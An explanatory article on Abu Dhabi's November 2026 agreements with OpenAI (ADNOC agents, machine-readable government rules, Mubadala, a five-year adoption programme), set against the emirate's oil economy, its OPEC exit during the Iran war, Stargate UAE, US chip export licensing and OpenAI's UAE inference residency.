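# The ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI Deal and Abu Dhabi's Four OpenAI Agreements of November 2026

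## The four agreements and the parties that signed them

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, signed four agreements with public bodies and companies in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and holds most of the country's oil. One agreement brings OpenAI's software into the emirate's state oil company, ADNOC. The others cover government rules that AI systems can read, investment analysis at the state investor Mubadala, and a five-year programme to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education in the UAE.

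Before the signings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, which runs the emirate's government. The fullest account of the day is Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a reprint of a text from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. By that account, the two men discussed the use of AI in government and in Abu Dhabi's main industries, and the emirate's progress towards becoming the world's first "fully AI-native government", roughly one that builds its routine work around AI systems. Sheikh Khaled then watched the parties sign.

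It was also the opening day of ADIPEC, Abu Dhabi's annual energy exhibition and conference. Sky News Arabia's *أدنوك توقّع اتفاقية شراكة نوعية مع أوبن إيه آي وجي42* (2026) places the ADNOC signing during that event, but WAM named no venue for any of the four signings.

Most of the public information about the agreements comes from the official text. Much of the international coverage paraphrases it, and Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يلتقي سام ألتمان ويشهد توقيع اتفاقيات* (2026), online by nine in the morning local time, is an Arabic version. WAM gave no price for any of the agreements. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web, that the companies had disclosed neither the value of the ADNOC deal nor a date for the rollout.

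### The parties and their owners

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. It now sells access to its GPT models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, to individuals, companies and governments. Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business by appointing its board. At that point the foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Abu Dhabi has also invested in OpenAI through MGX, an investment company backed by the emirate's sovereign wealth, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

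ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, belongs to the emirate. Its business covers oil and gas production, refining, sales and trading. Sultan Al Jaber, its managing director and group chief executive, is also the UAE's Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology.

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centres and sells AI services. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. Its group chief executive is Peng Xiao, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024. G42 is building the Stargate UAE data centre project in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, and is also OpenAI's partner in selling to Abu Dhabi customers.

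Inception42 is a subsidiary of G42. The official text states this in both languages: G42 signed the ADNOC agreement "through subsidiary company Inception42", and Al Bayan twice describes Inception42 as belonging to G42. The company was called Inception until recently, and G42's page about it, *Inception*, pairs the old name with the new logo. Middle East AI News' *First commercial product from G42's Inception announced* describes it as formerly the group's applied research arm, known for developing the Jais large language models. According to Campaign Middle East's *G42’s Inception rebrands to Inception42*, the new name, which the company began to roll out in June, accompanies a change from research institute to installer of AI agents in governments and large enterprises. Alan Griffin, the company's head of marketing, told the magazine that it was already operating inside the country's biggest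 institutions, but he did not name any.

The government of Abu Dhabi owns Mubadala, which invests the emirate's wealth at home and abroad. Middle East AI News lists Khaldoon Al Mubarak as Mubadala's managing director and group chief executive.

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE), part of the Abu Dhabi government, leads and governs Machine-Readable Government, the initiative to put policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can apply when they assist officials. In February, the DGE announced a partnership with G42's subsidiary, then still called Inception, to put AI into back-office functions, starting with procurement and personnel (Department of Government Enablement, 2026). The same announcement set a 2027 target for Abu Dhabi's AI-native government.

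Three of the Abu Dhabi parties are arms of the emirate or companies it owns, and a member of the ruling family chairs the group behind the other two. Because most of these parties belong to one government, the four agreements are better evidence of that government's policy than of wider demand for OpenAI's products. Four unconnected customers choosing OpenAI on the same day would have been strong evidence of such demand.

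### AI agents, inference and in-country inference

A model such as GPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running it over enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusting the numbers to improve its output. When training ends, the numbers stay fixed and the model is ready for use.

Running a finished model is called inference. The computer converts a request into numbers, passes them through the model and gets a small piece of text. It adds that piece to the text so far and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training and inference both rely on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. Each version of a model is trained once, but inference happens every time someone uses it.

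An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and data, instead of only answering a question. An engineer might ask a chatbot how the spacing of wells affects an oil field's output, then do the rest of the work alone. An agent could do the whole comparison of three well layouts. The model would choose a first step, perhaps fetching geological data from a company database. Ordinary software would carry out that step and return the result, which the model would use to choose the next step, perhaps a simulation. The loop continues until the task is finished or reaches a point where the operators require a person's approval. Such an agent needs access to the organisation's own data and programs, which a chatbot can do without, and an early error can spoil everything after it.

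Every turn of that loop is another round of inference, which sends data to wherever the model is running. The location matters to a state oil company or a food regulator because a foreign data centre puts confidential material under foreign law. In-country inference means running the model on computers inside the UAE.

OpenAI uses the term "inference residency" to mean that its models process a customer's data within a particular country or region. OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes this from data residency, which covers only where saved conversations and files are stored. A customer with only data residency can have files stored in Abu Dhabi but sent abroad each time the model processes them. OpenAI introduced inference residency in the UAE in August 2026. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*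 reported that only the United States and Europe already had it.

The guarantee covers only the work that GPUs do on a customer's content. Other steps, such as logging users in, routing requests and extracting text from an uploaded PDF, may still take place abroad. Material that a customer sends to an outside app or a web search falls under that provider's terms. At the end of August, GPT-5.2 was the only model that OpenAI offered with inference in the UAE, whether customers used ChatGPT or connected their own software to the model.

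These limits apply most directly to Machine-Readable Government, because WAM named OpenAI's UAE inference residency as the service behind it. Unless OpenAI had added other models by November, the initiative was running on GPT-5.2. It is less clear whether the limits apply to ADNOC. WAM wrote of "in-country inference infrastructure" for the oil company, and Stanciuc reported that G42 would provide the computing, but neither description establishes whether this is the same service on the same terms. WAM did not say where the computing for the Mubadala agreement or the five-year programme would be located.

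### The agreements side by side

The table sets out the terms made public on the day of signing.

| Agreement | Signatories | Purpose | Stated duration | Status on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNOC | ADNOC, G42 (through Inception42) and OpenAI | AI agents across ADNOC's operations, starting with plans for oil and gas fields | "Multi-year", with no number of years | Planned, with no public start date |
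| Machine-Readable Government | Abu Dhabi Government and OpenAI; DGE leads | Rules in machine-readable form, so that AI systems can help officials with routine compliance checks | Not stated | One pilot running, on food imports; wider use planned |
| Mubadala | Mubadala, Inception42 and OpenAI | AI for investment analysis, finding opportunities and assessing risk | Not stated | Not stated |
| Five-year programme | Inception42 and OpenAI | Adoption of OpenAI's models in government, business and education across the UAE | Five years | Planned, with no public start date |

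Only the food-import pilot was in use when the parties signed. It runs at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority, and WAM described it as "already in production", meaning that it handles real work, not just trials. WAM did not report how many import applications it had handled. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) correctly distinguishes the goal of an AI-native government from the one pilot that exists.

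The government agreement also differs from the other three in form. WAM described the others as "signed", but wrote that the Abu Dhabi Government and OpenAI had "launched" this one, and named no official who signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, counts it among the deals signed that day, citing the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press office. The count of four must include it, since there are only three others. Exactly what the government signed, and for how long, is not public.

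Stanciuc, Sky News Arabia and MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) all report that the ADNOC agreement runs for several years, but none gives the exact number. Their wording is so similar that all three probably drew on the same company announcement, so they count as one source on this point.

ADNOC says that it will be the first energy company to use a platform that Stanciuc identifies as OpenAI Frontier, launched in February 2026, on which organisations build and manage AI agents. This is a much smaller claim than being the first to use advanced AI. The official English text, from WAM, is less specific because it calls ADNOC the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's "frontier technology", and in lower case "frontier" means only "most advanced". The Arabic version has "advanced artificial intelligence".

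Some of the coverage also gives the impression that education has an agreement of its own. Free Press Journal opened its report with four agreements "covering government services, energy, investment and education", which reads as one subject for each. The headline of The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) puts education on a level with government services. In WAM's text, education comes up only in the five-year agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI, next to government and business. (Further down, Free Press Journal describes that agreement correctly.)

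Two of the agreements cover government. Machine-Readable Government is limited to checking applications for permits, certificates and similar documents against a defined set of rules. The five-year programme covers the general adoption of AI by public bodies, with OpenAI supplying models and engineers and Inception42 supplying applications and consultants. WAM did not name any ministry, school or university that would be the first to use it.

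## How Abu Dhabi came to invest oil money in AI, 2017 to 2026

In October 2017, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, launched a national AI strategy and appointed Omar Al Olama, then 27, as the world's first minister for AI. A fuller strategy, running to 2031, followed in 2019. It estimated that AI could add up to AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) to the economy. It listed energy and natural resources among the priority industries, along with transport, tourism, health care and cybersecurity, so using AI in the oil business was part of the policy early on.

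The strategy was federal, but Abu Dhabi built most of the institutions. G42 was founded there in 2018. In October 2019 the emirate announced a graduate university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), whose first students started in January 2021. Sultan Al Jaber, who already ran ADNOC, was the founding chairman of its board of trustees. In 2020 the state investor Mubadala transferred its data centre company, Khazna, and an IT services firm, Injazat, to G42 in exchange for shares in G42, which would later build data centres for OpenAI.

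Some of the money goes through the government's budget. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi announced a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 that commits AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) and aims to create an AI-native government.

### MGX and the $100 billion target

In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president and Abu Dhabi's ruler, created a council to direct the emirate's policy and investment in AI. His brother Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, also became chairman of the council. Two months later the council set up MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX as well, and Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, became its vice-chairman. MGX invests in data centres, computer chips and companies that develop AI, including OpenAI.

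Bloomberg reported in March 2024, citing people familiar with the plans, that MGX could have more than $100 billion under management within a few years. That target is for the value of everything MGX manages, which grows when MGX invests more money or when the companies it already owns become more valuable. Shares in leading AI companies have risen steeply in price, so MGX could reach $100 billion after spending much less than that. The target is therefore a poor measure of how much oil income Abu Dhabi has put into AI.

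In September 2024 MGX, Microsoft and the asset managers BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners launched a joint fund for data centres and the power to run them. They aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and to reach as much as $100 billion by borrowing. This total is separate from the $100 billion figure above, and most of it would come from outside investors and lenders. In October 2025 the partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, in a deal worth about $40 billion.

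### From ADNOC's profits to data centres

The UAE's constitution gives each emirate ownership of the natural resources in its territory. Abu Dhabi has 96 per cent of the country's oil reserves and 90 per cent of its gas, according to US government figures cited by JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Oil income therefore goes mainly to Abu Dhabi's treasury, and the other six emirates depend on Abu Dhabi for much of the federal budget.

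ADNOC and its foreign partners sell Abu Dhabi's oil and gas and pay the emirate royalties and taxes. ADNOC, a state company, also pays it dividends. The treasury covers the government's costs and passes surplus funds to the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund founded in 1976 that invests mostly abroad. The government has also put capital into Mubadala, which helped found MGX. Mubadala and MGX buy shares in AI companies and pay for data centres.

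"Oil money" fairly describes the source of Abu Dhabi's wealth, but not the funding of each deal. Outsiders cannot trace specific oil revenue to a specific data centre. Mubadala also raises money by borrowing and selling assets, and MGX invests alongside outside investors.

The same few people oversee several of the steps between Abu Dhabi's oil income and its AI investments. Al Bayan reported on 5 November that Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled chaired a meeting of ADNOC's executive committee during ADIPEC 2026, and that those present included Al Jaber, Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala and Jassem Al Zaabi, the head of Abu Dhabi's finance department. ADNOC produces the oil income, the finance department collects it and Mubadala invests part of it.

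How much the UAE still depends on oil varies with the measure. Official statistics put oil and gas at about 22.5 per cent of the country's gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025. In the emirate of Abu Dhabi, the share was about 45 per cent in 2024. Both figures use constant prices, so they follow the volume of oil produced and hardly change with its price. Oil and gas provide a larger share of government revenue, which does depend on the price. Based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) accounts, that share was roughly half for the UAE as a whole in the years before the war, and it was higher for Abu Dhabi alone. Even this leaves out the returns on sovereign investments, which earlier oil income paid for.

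The latest growth figures suggest that oil's share of the economy is slowly declining. Jain (2026), in *UAE economy grows 3% in first quarter despite impact of regional war*, reported that non-oil GDP rose 4.8 per cent between January and March, compared with 3 per cent for the whole economy. If oil was still between a fifth and a quarter of the economy, these rates imply that oil and gas output fell by about 3 per cent in a quarter that included only one month of the war.

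### The Iran war and the exit from OPEC

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and the fighting severely disrupted energy supplies from the Gulf. Most of the region's oil leaves by tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage along Iran's coast. The UAE was less exposed than most of its neighbours because it also has a coast outside the strait. A pipeline opened in 2012 can carry at least 1.5 million barrels of crude a day from Abu Dhabi's onshore fields to Fujairah, a port on that coast. During the war Abu Dhabi also rapidly expanded ship-to-ship transfers to move crude past the strait, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), a Reuters story published on the day of the OpenAI signings.

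In April, weeks into the war, the UAE announced that it would leave the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) after 59 years as a member. OPEC and OPEC+, a wider group that includes its allies, limit members' production to support prices. The UAE left both on 1 May. Atkinson (2026) argued in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* that the decision shocked markets at first, but that years of growing tension had signalled it.

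In August 2025 ADNOC could produce 4.85 million barrels a day, S&P Global reported, but the UAE's quota held it to around 3 million, leaving idle more than a third of the capacity it had paid for. The UAE said it left OPEC to prioritise expanding that capacity, as reported in Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world crude production could fall from 35 to 31 per cent, according to US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

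ADNOC now aims for a capacity of 5 million barrels a day in 2027, according to *Adnoc prepares new wave of oil and gas tenders for 2027* (Gnana, 2026), which came out a week before ADIPEC. Published figures for the UAE's oil measure several things, which the table lists separately.

| What is measured | Million barrels a day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Production capacity, August 2025 | 4.85 | S&P Global |
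| Crude output, August 2025 | About 3 | S&P Global |
| OPEC+ quota for May 2026, had the UAE stayed | About 3.45 | Calculated from MarineLink |
| Crude output, September 2026, OPEC's figure | 3.917 | MarineLink |
| Crude output, September 2026, International Energy Agency's estimate | 4.4 | MarineLink |
| Crude, condensate and other liquids, September 2026, same agency | 5.3 | MarineLink |
| Capacity target for 2027 | 5 | Gnana |

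The two estimates of crude output for September differ by nearly half a million barrels a day. Both are well above what OPEC+ would have allowed, though the lower one exceeds the old quota by slightly less than that difference. OPEC's own figure, which it compiles from outside sources, was 15 per cent higher than in February, the last month before the disruption. ADNOC told Reuters that the data was wrong and the report inaccurate, but did not identify an error or supply other numbers. The same day, the energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, told ADIPEC that exports had at times been better than before the war, but he gave no precise figures.

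Analysts disagree about how much the exit from OPEC contributed. Rahul Choudhary of the consultancy Rystad Energy told Reuters that leaving had "clearly helped". Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects, another consultancy, said output had recovered to above its pre-war level in June, mainly because the UAE was willing to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours. The neighbours' output partly supports Bronze's explanation. Apart from Oman, the remaining OPEC+ members in the region were producing less than their quotas allowed, so the war was limiting their output rather than the quotas. But a UAE still bound by its quota could not have raised output as far above its February level, even if it had taken the same shipping risks.

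### What the war did to growth and public finance

The economic damage was smaller in the UAE than in the region as a whole. In October the IMF, having cut its outlook by 6.8 percentage points, forecast that the Gulf economies would shrink by 4.8 per cent in 2026 (Nagraj, 2026, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*). It had expected the UAE's economy to shrink too, but by 18 November it was forecasting growth of 0.2 per cent for 2026 and 7.3 per cent for 2027 (Rahman, 2026, *IMF puts UAE back into growth territory for 2026*).

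Timing probably explains why the economy grew so little over the year despite record oil production in September. Output passed its pre-war level only in June, so the economy had months of lost exports to make up, and the war affected trade and travel as well as oil. The growth forecast for 2027 is high partly because it is measured against a weak year.

The war both helped and hurt the budget. Oil prices reached their highest level in several years, and from the summer the UAE was selling more barrels than before the war, so its monthly oil income was probably higher than in February. But it had lost sales in the spring, and it faced higher shipping costs and the expense of protecting energy sites and building the new export routes that al-Mazrouei promised at ADIPEC.

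An IMF mission that visited in July attributed the economy's resilience to the country's "strong buffers", a central bank support package for financial institutions, and the rerouting of oil and other trade, according to TradeArabia's *UAE economy shows remarkable resilience to conflict says IMF* (2026). Much of those buffers is Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, which also pays for the emirate's AI investments. A longer interruption to exports would have made these two uses compete for the same money. As it was, Abu Dhabi signed the OpenAI agreements in the ninth month of the war.

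The war also set the agenda for ADIPEC 2026, which ran from 2 to 5 November with more than 2,250 exhibitors. Al Jaber opened the event by warning that the disruption had drawn nearly a billion barrels from the world's oil markets, and he called for investment in AI and in more resilient supply chains (Gnana, 2026, *Dr Sultan Al Jaber urges energy security overhaul*). Oil prices fell by nearly 4 per cent that day on hopes of peace talks. *Energy security, AI and supply deals take centre stage* (Rahman, 2026) reported that concerns about the war and the growing use of AI in oil and gas dominated the discussions. ADNOC could therefore present its agreement with OpenAI as a way to make supply more dependable as well as cheaper.

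### The gas project ADNOC approved on the same day

On 2 November ADNOC also took its final investment decision on Ruwais Diyab, committing the money to build a gas development in the west of the emirate. The gas is "unconventional", meaning it sits in rock so dense that producers usually have to fracture the rock before gas will flow. Production should start in 2029 at 345 million cubic feet a day and continue for 25 years, and could eventually rise to 1 billion, according to MEED's *Adnoc awards contract for Ruwais Diyab unconventional gas* (2026). Enerdata's *ADNOC reaches FID on 3.6 bcm/year Ruwais Diyab gas project* (2026) gives the initial rate as about 3.6 billion cubic metres a year.

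This is a modest amount by ADNOC's standards. The offshore Ghasha concession, also under development, should produce 1.8 billion cubic feet a day, more than five times as much. Over 25 years at the initial rate, Ruwais Diyab would yield about 3 trillion cubic feet. Abu Dhabi has an estimated 460 trillion cubic feet of unconventional gas in the ground and could recover 160 trillion of it, according to the energy analyst Robin Mills (2025). The project matters mainly as a test of whether ADNOC can produce more of Abu Dhabi's unconventional gas at a reasonable cost.

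It is also one of several large commitments to oil and gas. In November 2025 ADNOC's board approved a plan to invest $150 billion from 2026 to 2030, JPT reported. ADNOC's listed gas company has a $28 billion programme for the same years, according to MEED's *Adnoc Gas announces progress on projects under execution* (2026). In July 2026, during the war, ADNOC and its partners TotalEnergies, Eni and China National Petroleum Corporation committed $6.2 billion to the offshore Umm Shaif gas cap project, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *ADNOC accelerates gas growth strategy with US$6.2bn final investment decision* (2026).

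MGX's $100 billion is a reported target for the value of a portfolio, with no fixed date, while ADNOC's $150 billion is a board-approved five-year spending plan, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, Abu Dhabi is plainly not cutting its investment in oil and gas to pay for AI.

### Is Abu Dhabi shifting from oil to AI?

The case for seeing AI as the successor to oil as a source of growth rests on a long-standing aim. In a 2015 speech Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince, argued that if the country invested well, it would celebrate the day it shipped its last barrel of oil, perhaps 50 years away. On this view, the emirate is turning a resource that will run out, or that buyers may stop wanting, into companies, skills and foreign shareholdings that can go on earning. The institutions founded since 2017 fit that aim, and oil's shrinking share of GDP is consistent with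 it.

The GDP figures are weak evidence of how much AI has helped reduce the economy's dependence on oil. "Non-oil" also includes banking, construction, tourism and trade, which the UAE was expanding long before 2017. Rising share prices don't settle the question either, because a stake in an American AI company may make Abu Dhabi richer while doing little for employment or production at home.

The other reading is that AI is one more use for oil income and a new source of demand for gas. ADNOC's conduct in 2026 supports this. The company was raising its production capacity, its government had left OPEC so that ADNOC could use that capacity, and it approved two major gas projects within four months. Three days after he watched the signing of the OpenAI agreements, Sheikh Khaled reportedly urged ADNOC's executive committee to keep investing in production capacity and to use advanced technology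 to improve efficiency.

AI data centres are plausibly a source of demand for gas, although their importance is easy to exaggerate. They need electricity day and night, and gas plants supply much of the UAE's power, alongside nuclear and solar. The Culled Criterion's *ADNOC Deploys OpenAI Frontier at ADIPEC* (2026), an article produced with AI assistance, says that ADNOC explicitly counts AI data centres among its sources of gas demand. Roughly calculated, efficient power stations burning all the initial output of Ruwais Diyab could generate at most about 2.5 gigawatts, while Stargate UAE would need about 1 gigawatt at its full planned size. One very large data centre project could therefore use a substantial part of the output of one small gas development. But ADNOC has broader reasons to produce the gas. The official account of its board meeting, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President chairs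 ADNOC Board of Directors meeting at Habshan Complex* (2025), links unconventional resources to the UAE's self-sufficiency in gas and to growing worldwide demand.

The two readings differ most over what would happen if oil income fell for a long time. If AI had replaced oil, the AI businesses would by then support themselves and contribute to the budget, whereas if AI is mainly a use for oil income, the investments would slow as oil revenue fell. The 2026 war did not test this, because high prices and rerouted exports protected the revenue. It did show that AI has limits as insurance, because the same conflict threatens both oil terminals and data centres inside the UAE, though not MGX's holdings abroad.

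For now the evidence favours the second reading. "Shift from oil to AI" describes an ambition for the coming decades, but in 2026 Abu Dhabi was expanding both and using oil income to pay for AI. The ADNOC agreement links the two more closely, because the first planned use of OpenAI's agents is to help design oil and gas fields. If the agents do this well, the emirate will earn more from those fields and have more to invest in AI or elsewhere.

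## OpenAI and G42 in the UAE, from the 2023 partnership to local data centres

Abu Dhabi can pay for data centres with oil income, but it has to get the most advanced AI chips and OpenAI's models from American companies. OpenAI became one of these suppliers on 18 October 2023, when it announced a partnership with G42. Sam Altman travelled to Dubai to arrange the partnership, according to The Wire China (2023).

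G42 planned to build products on OpenAI's models and sell them to organisations in the UAE and the wider region. It listed financial services, energy, health care and public services as the main markets. It also promised to provide its own computing capacity for OpenAI's inference, in data centres running Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The companies announced no customers or price. They divided the work much as they did in the ADNOC agreement three years later, with OpenAI providing the models and G42 providing computing in the UAE.

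### G42's break with its Chinese suppliers

G42 also had many business relationships in China, which worried American officials. Their main fear was that American technology would reach China through Abu Dhabi. Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune that the Biden administration had pushed G42 to cut ties with companies such as Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer under US sanctions. In late November 2023, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had been investigating G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies.

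Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, responded at a conference in Abu Dhabi that G42 had frameworks to protect and classify data and that the safety of its AI systems was "fairly well addressed", but he gave no specifics (The Circuit, *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*). In December he told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware, explaining that "we cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023). He presented this as a commercial decision and did not concede the allegations. G42 needed American chips, and he said its American partners had given it the impression that it had to be "very cautious" (Al-Monitor, 2023).

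The promise did not satisfy Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In January 2024 he asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to export to organisations on that list, and the department often refuses. In the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), Gallagher alleged that Xiao was affiliated with a large network of companies supporting China's military. He said that OpenAI, Microsoft and Dell's dealings with G42 exposed them to theft of their technology. He was also suspicious of MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, because of its links with Chinese universities under US export controls, according to the text of the letter published by The Cipher Brief.

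The committee's public summary contains evidence of relationships and risk, but no case in which G42 itself passed American technology to China. The Commerce Department did not put G42 on the list, and in February 2024 G42's investment fund said it had sold its holdings in Chinese companies.

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment followed in April. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure. The two companies also signed what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract on security and the responsible use of AI. They drafted it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, but Microsoft's announcement gave few details of its terms. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the investment that June because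 it had pushed out Huawei. Washington had evidently decided that tying G42 to an American company would control the risk better than cutting it off.

### Stargate UAE

In January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States. Abu Dhabi was a good site for a foreign branch because it had plenty of energy, could build quickly and had good connections to other markets. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* identifies these advantages as attractive to American AI companies.

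On 15 May President Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of available electrical power. It would be the largest such project outside the United States, with G42 leading a group of American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

A week later OpenAI announced that it would use the first gigawatt. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives 2026 as the expected opening date for the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the project. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres. OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It was unclear what this meant, since people there could already use ChatGPT.

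| Project | Planned capacity | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 gigawatts | First phase under construction; plans for the rest under review |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 gigawatt | Under construction |
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Due by the end of 2026, with no public confirmation that it was running |

G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate the data centre, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Nvidia makes the chips and Cisco the networking equipment. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is also a partner. Reuters put the cost of the full gigawatt of capacity at $30 billion in a story that The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*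 (2026).

Altman met Sheikh Mohamed in Abu Dhabi on 27 September 2025 to discuss cooperation in AI research and its uses. The official account on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025), mentions no new agreement. It lists Sheikh Khaled, Sheikh Tahnoon of G42 and Ahmed Al Kuttab, chairman of the Department of Government Enablement, among those present. All three had roles in the emirate or its companies that were directly relevant to the November 2026 deals, though that does not mean the deals began at this meeting. MBZUAI also gave Altman its first honorary doctorate.

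It is doubtful whether any of Stargate UAE was working by early December 2026. In August tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* described it as starting to come online in phases. But on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as "expected", and a press release of 17 November, carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described them as "supposed to be live this year". OpenAI and G42 do not appear to have announced an opening, which was due by the end of December.

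OpenAI was already running models for customers in the UAE by then, but this does not show which data centres the November agreements cover. The official text refers only to "UAE data centres", which could include the Azure sites that G42 and OpenAI had planned to use in 2023.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the full gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. If he is right, the 5-gigawatt campus would far exceed the country's own needs. In October 2026 Xiao presented AI services as a possible export. At full capacity the campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

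### Why the chips need American licences

Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to export Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to the UAE. The requirement dates from October 2023, when the bureau extended its China chip controls to more than 40 other countries to stop Chinese companies from obtaining the chips through third countries. Each application covers a particular buyer and use, and the bureau can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

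The May 2025 agreement promised the UAE a much larger supply of chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it allowed imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a year's imports would need about a gigawatt, the whole planned capacity of Stargate UAE.

The exporters still needed licences, which came slowly. Microsoft received one in September 2025 for its own data centres in the UAE. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, well below the 100,000 a year that G42's reported share would allow. The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them in full.

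The UAE also made political commitments in return for the technology. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American part of Stargate. Washington can enforce such commitments because data centres need a steady supply of new chips, and it could refuse the next licence if it believed Abu Dhabi had broken its commitments.

The two governments and their critics disagree about how well the conditions can prevent misuse. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in May 2025 that smuggling would be easy to detect because the chips sit in racks that weigh about two tons and that an inspector can count. This argument addresses the fear that someone will ship the hardware to China, but it is weaker against the possibility that a Chinese company will rent the chips over the internet, which leaves every rack in place. To prevent that, the operators have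 to check who their customers are and what they are doing. Giving most of the chips to American companies makes such checks easier for Washington to enforce.

### What UAE inference residency keeps in the country

OpenAI introduced its local services in two stages, starting with data residency in November 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users*). OpenAI named G42 and Mubadala among the organisations in the UAE that used its technology. VentureBeat noted that the company offered inference residency only in the United States at the time. It became available in the UAE in August 2026.

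If an official uploads a PDF of an import application to a ChatGPT account with this protection, OpenAI may do the preparatory work, including extracting the text, abroad. GPUs in the UAE then run the model on the text to produce the answer. OpenAI stores the file, the conversation and the backup copies in the UAE.

An organisation can also connect its own software to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), but the conditions are stricter. OpenAI requires additional approval for any customer that selects the UAE. It normally keeps records of prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, but these customers must use one of two settings that leave the content of their requests out of the records. The stricter setting, Zero Data Retention, also stops OpenAI from storing content for later use in some of its services.

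Both settings have exceptions. OpenAI keeps any image that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also withdraw the exemption for a particular customer and model after giving written notice. Its staff may then read content that its software has flagged.

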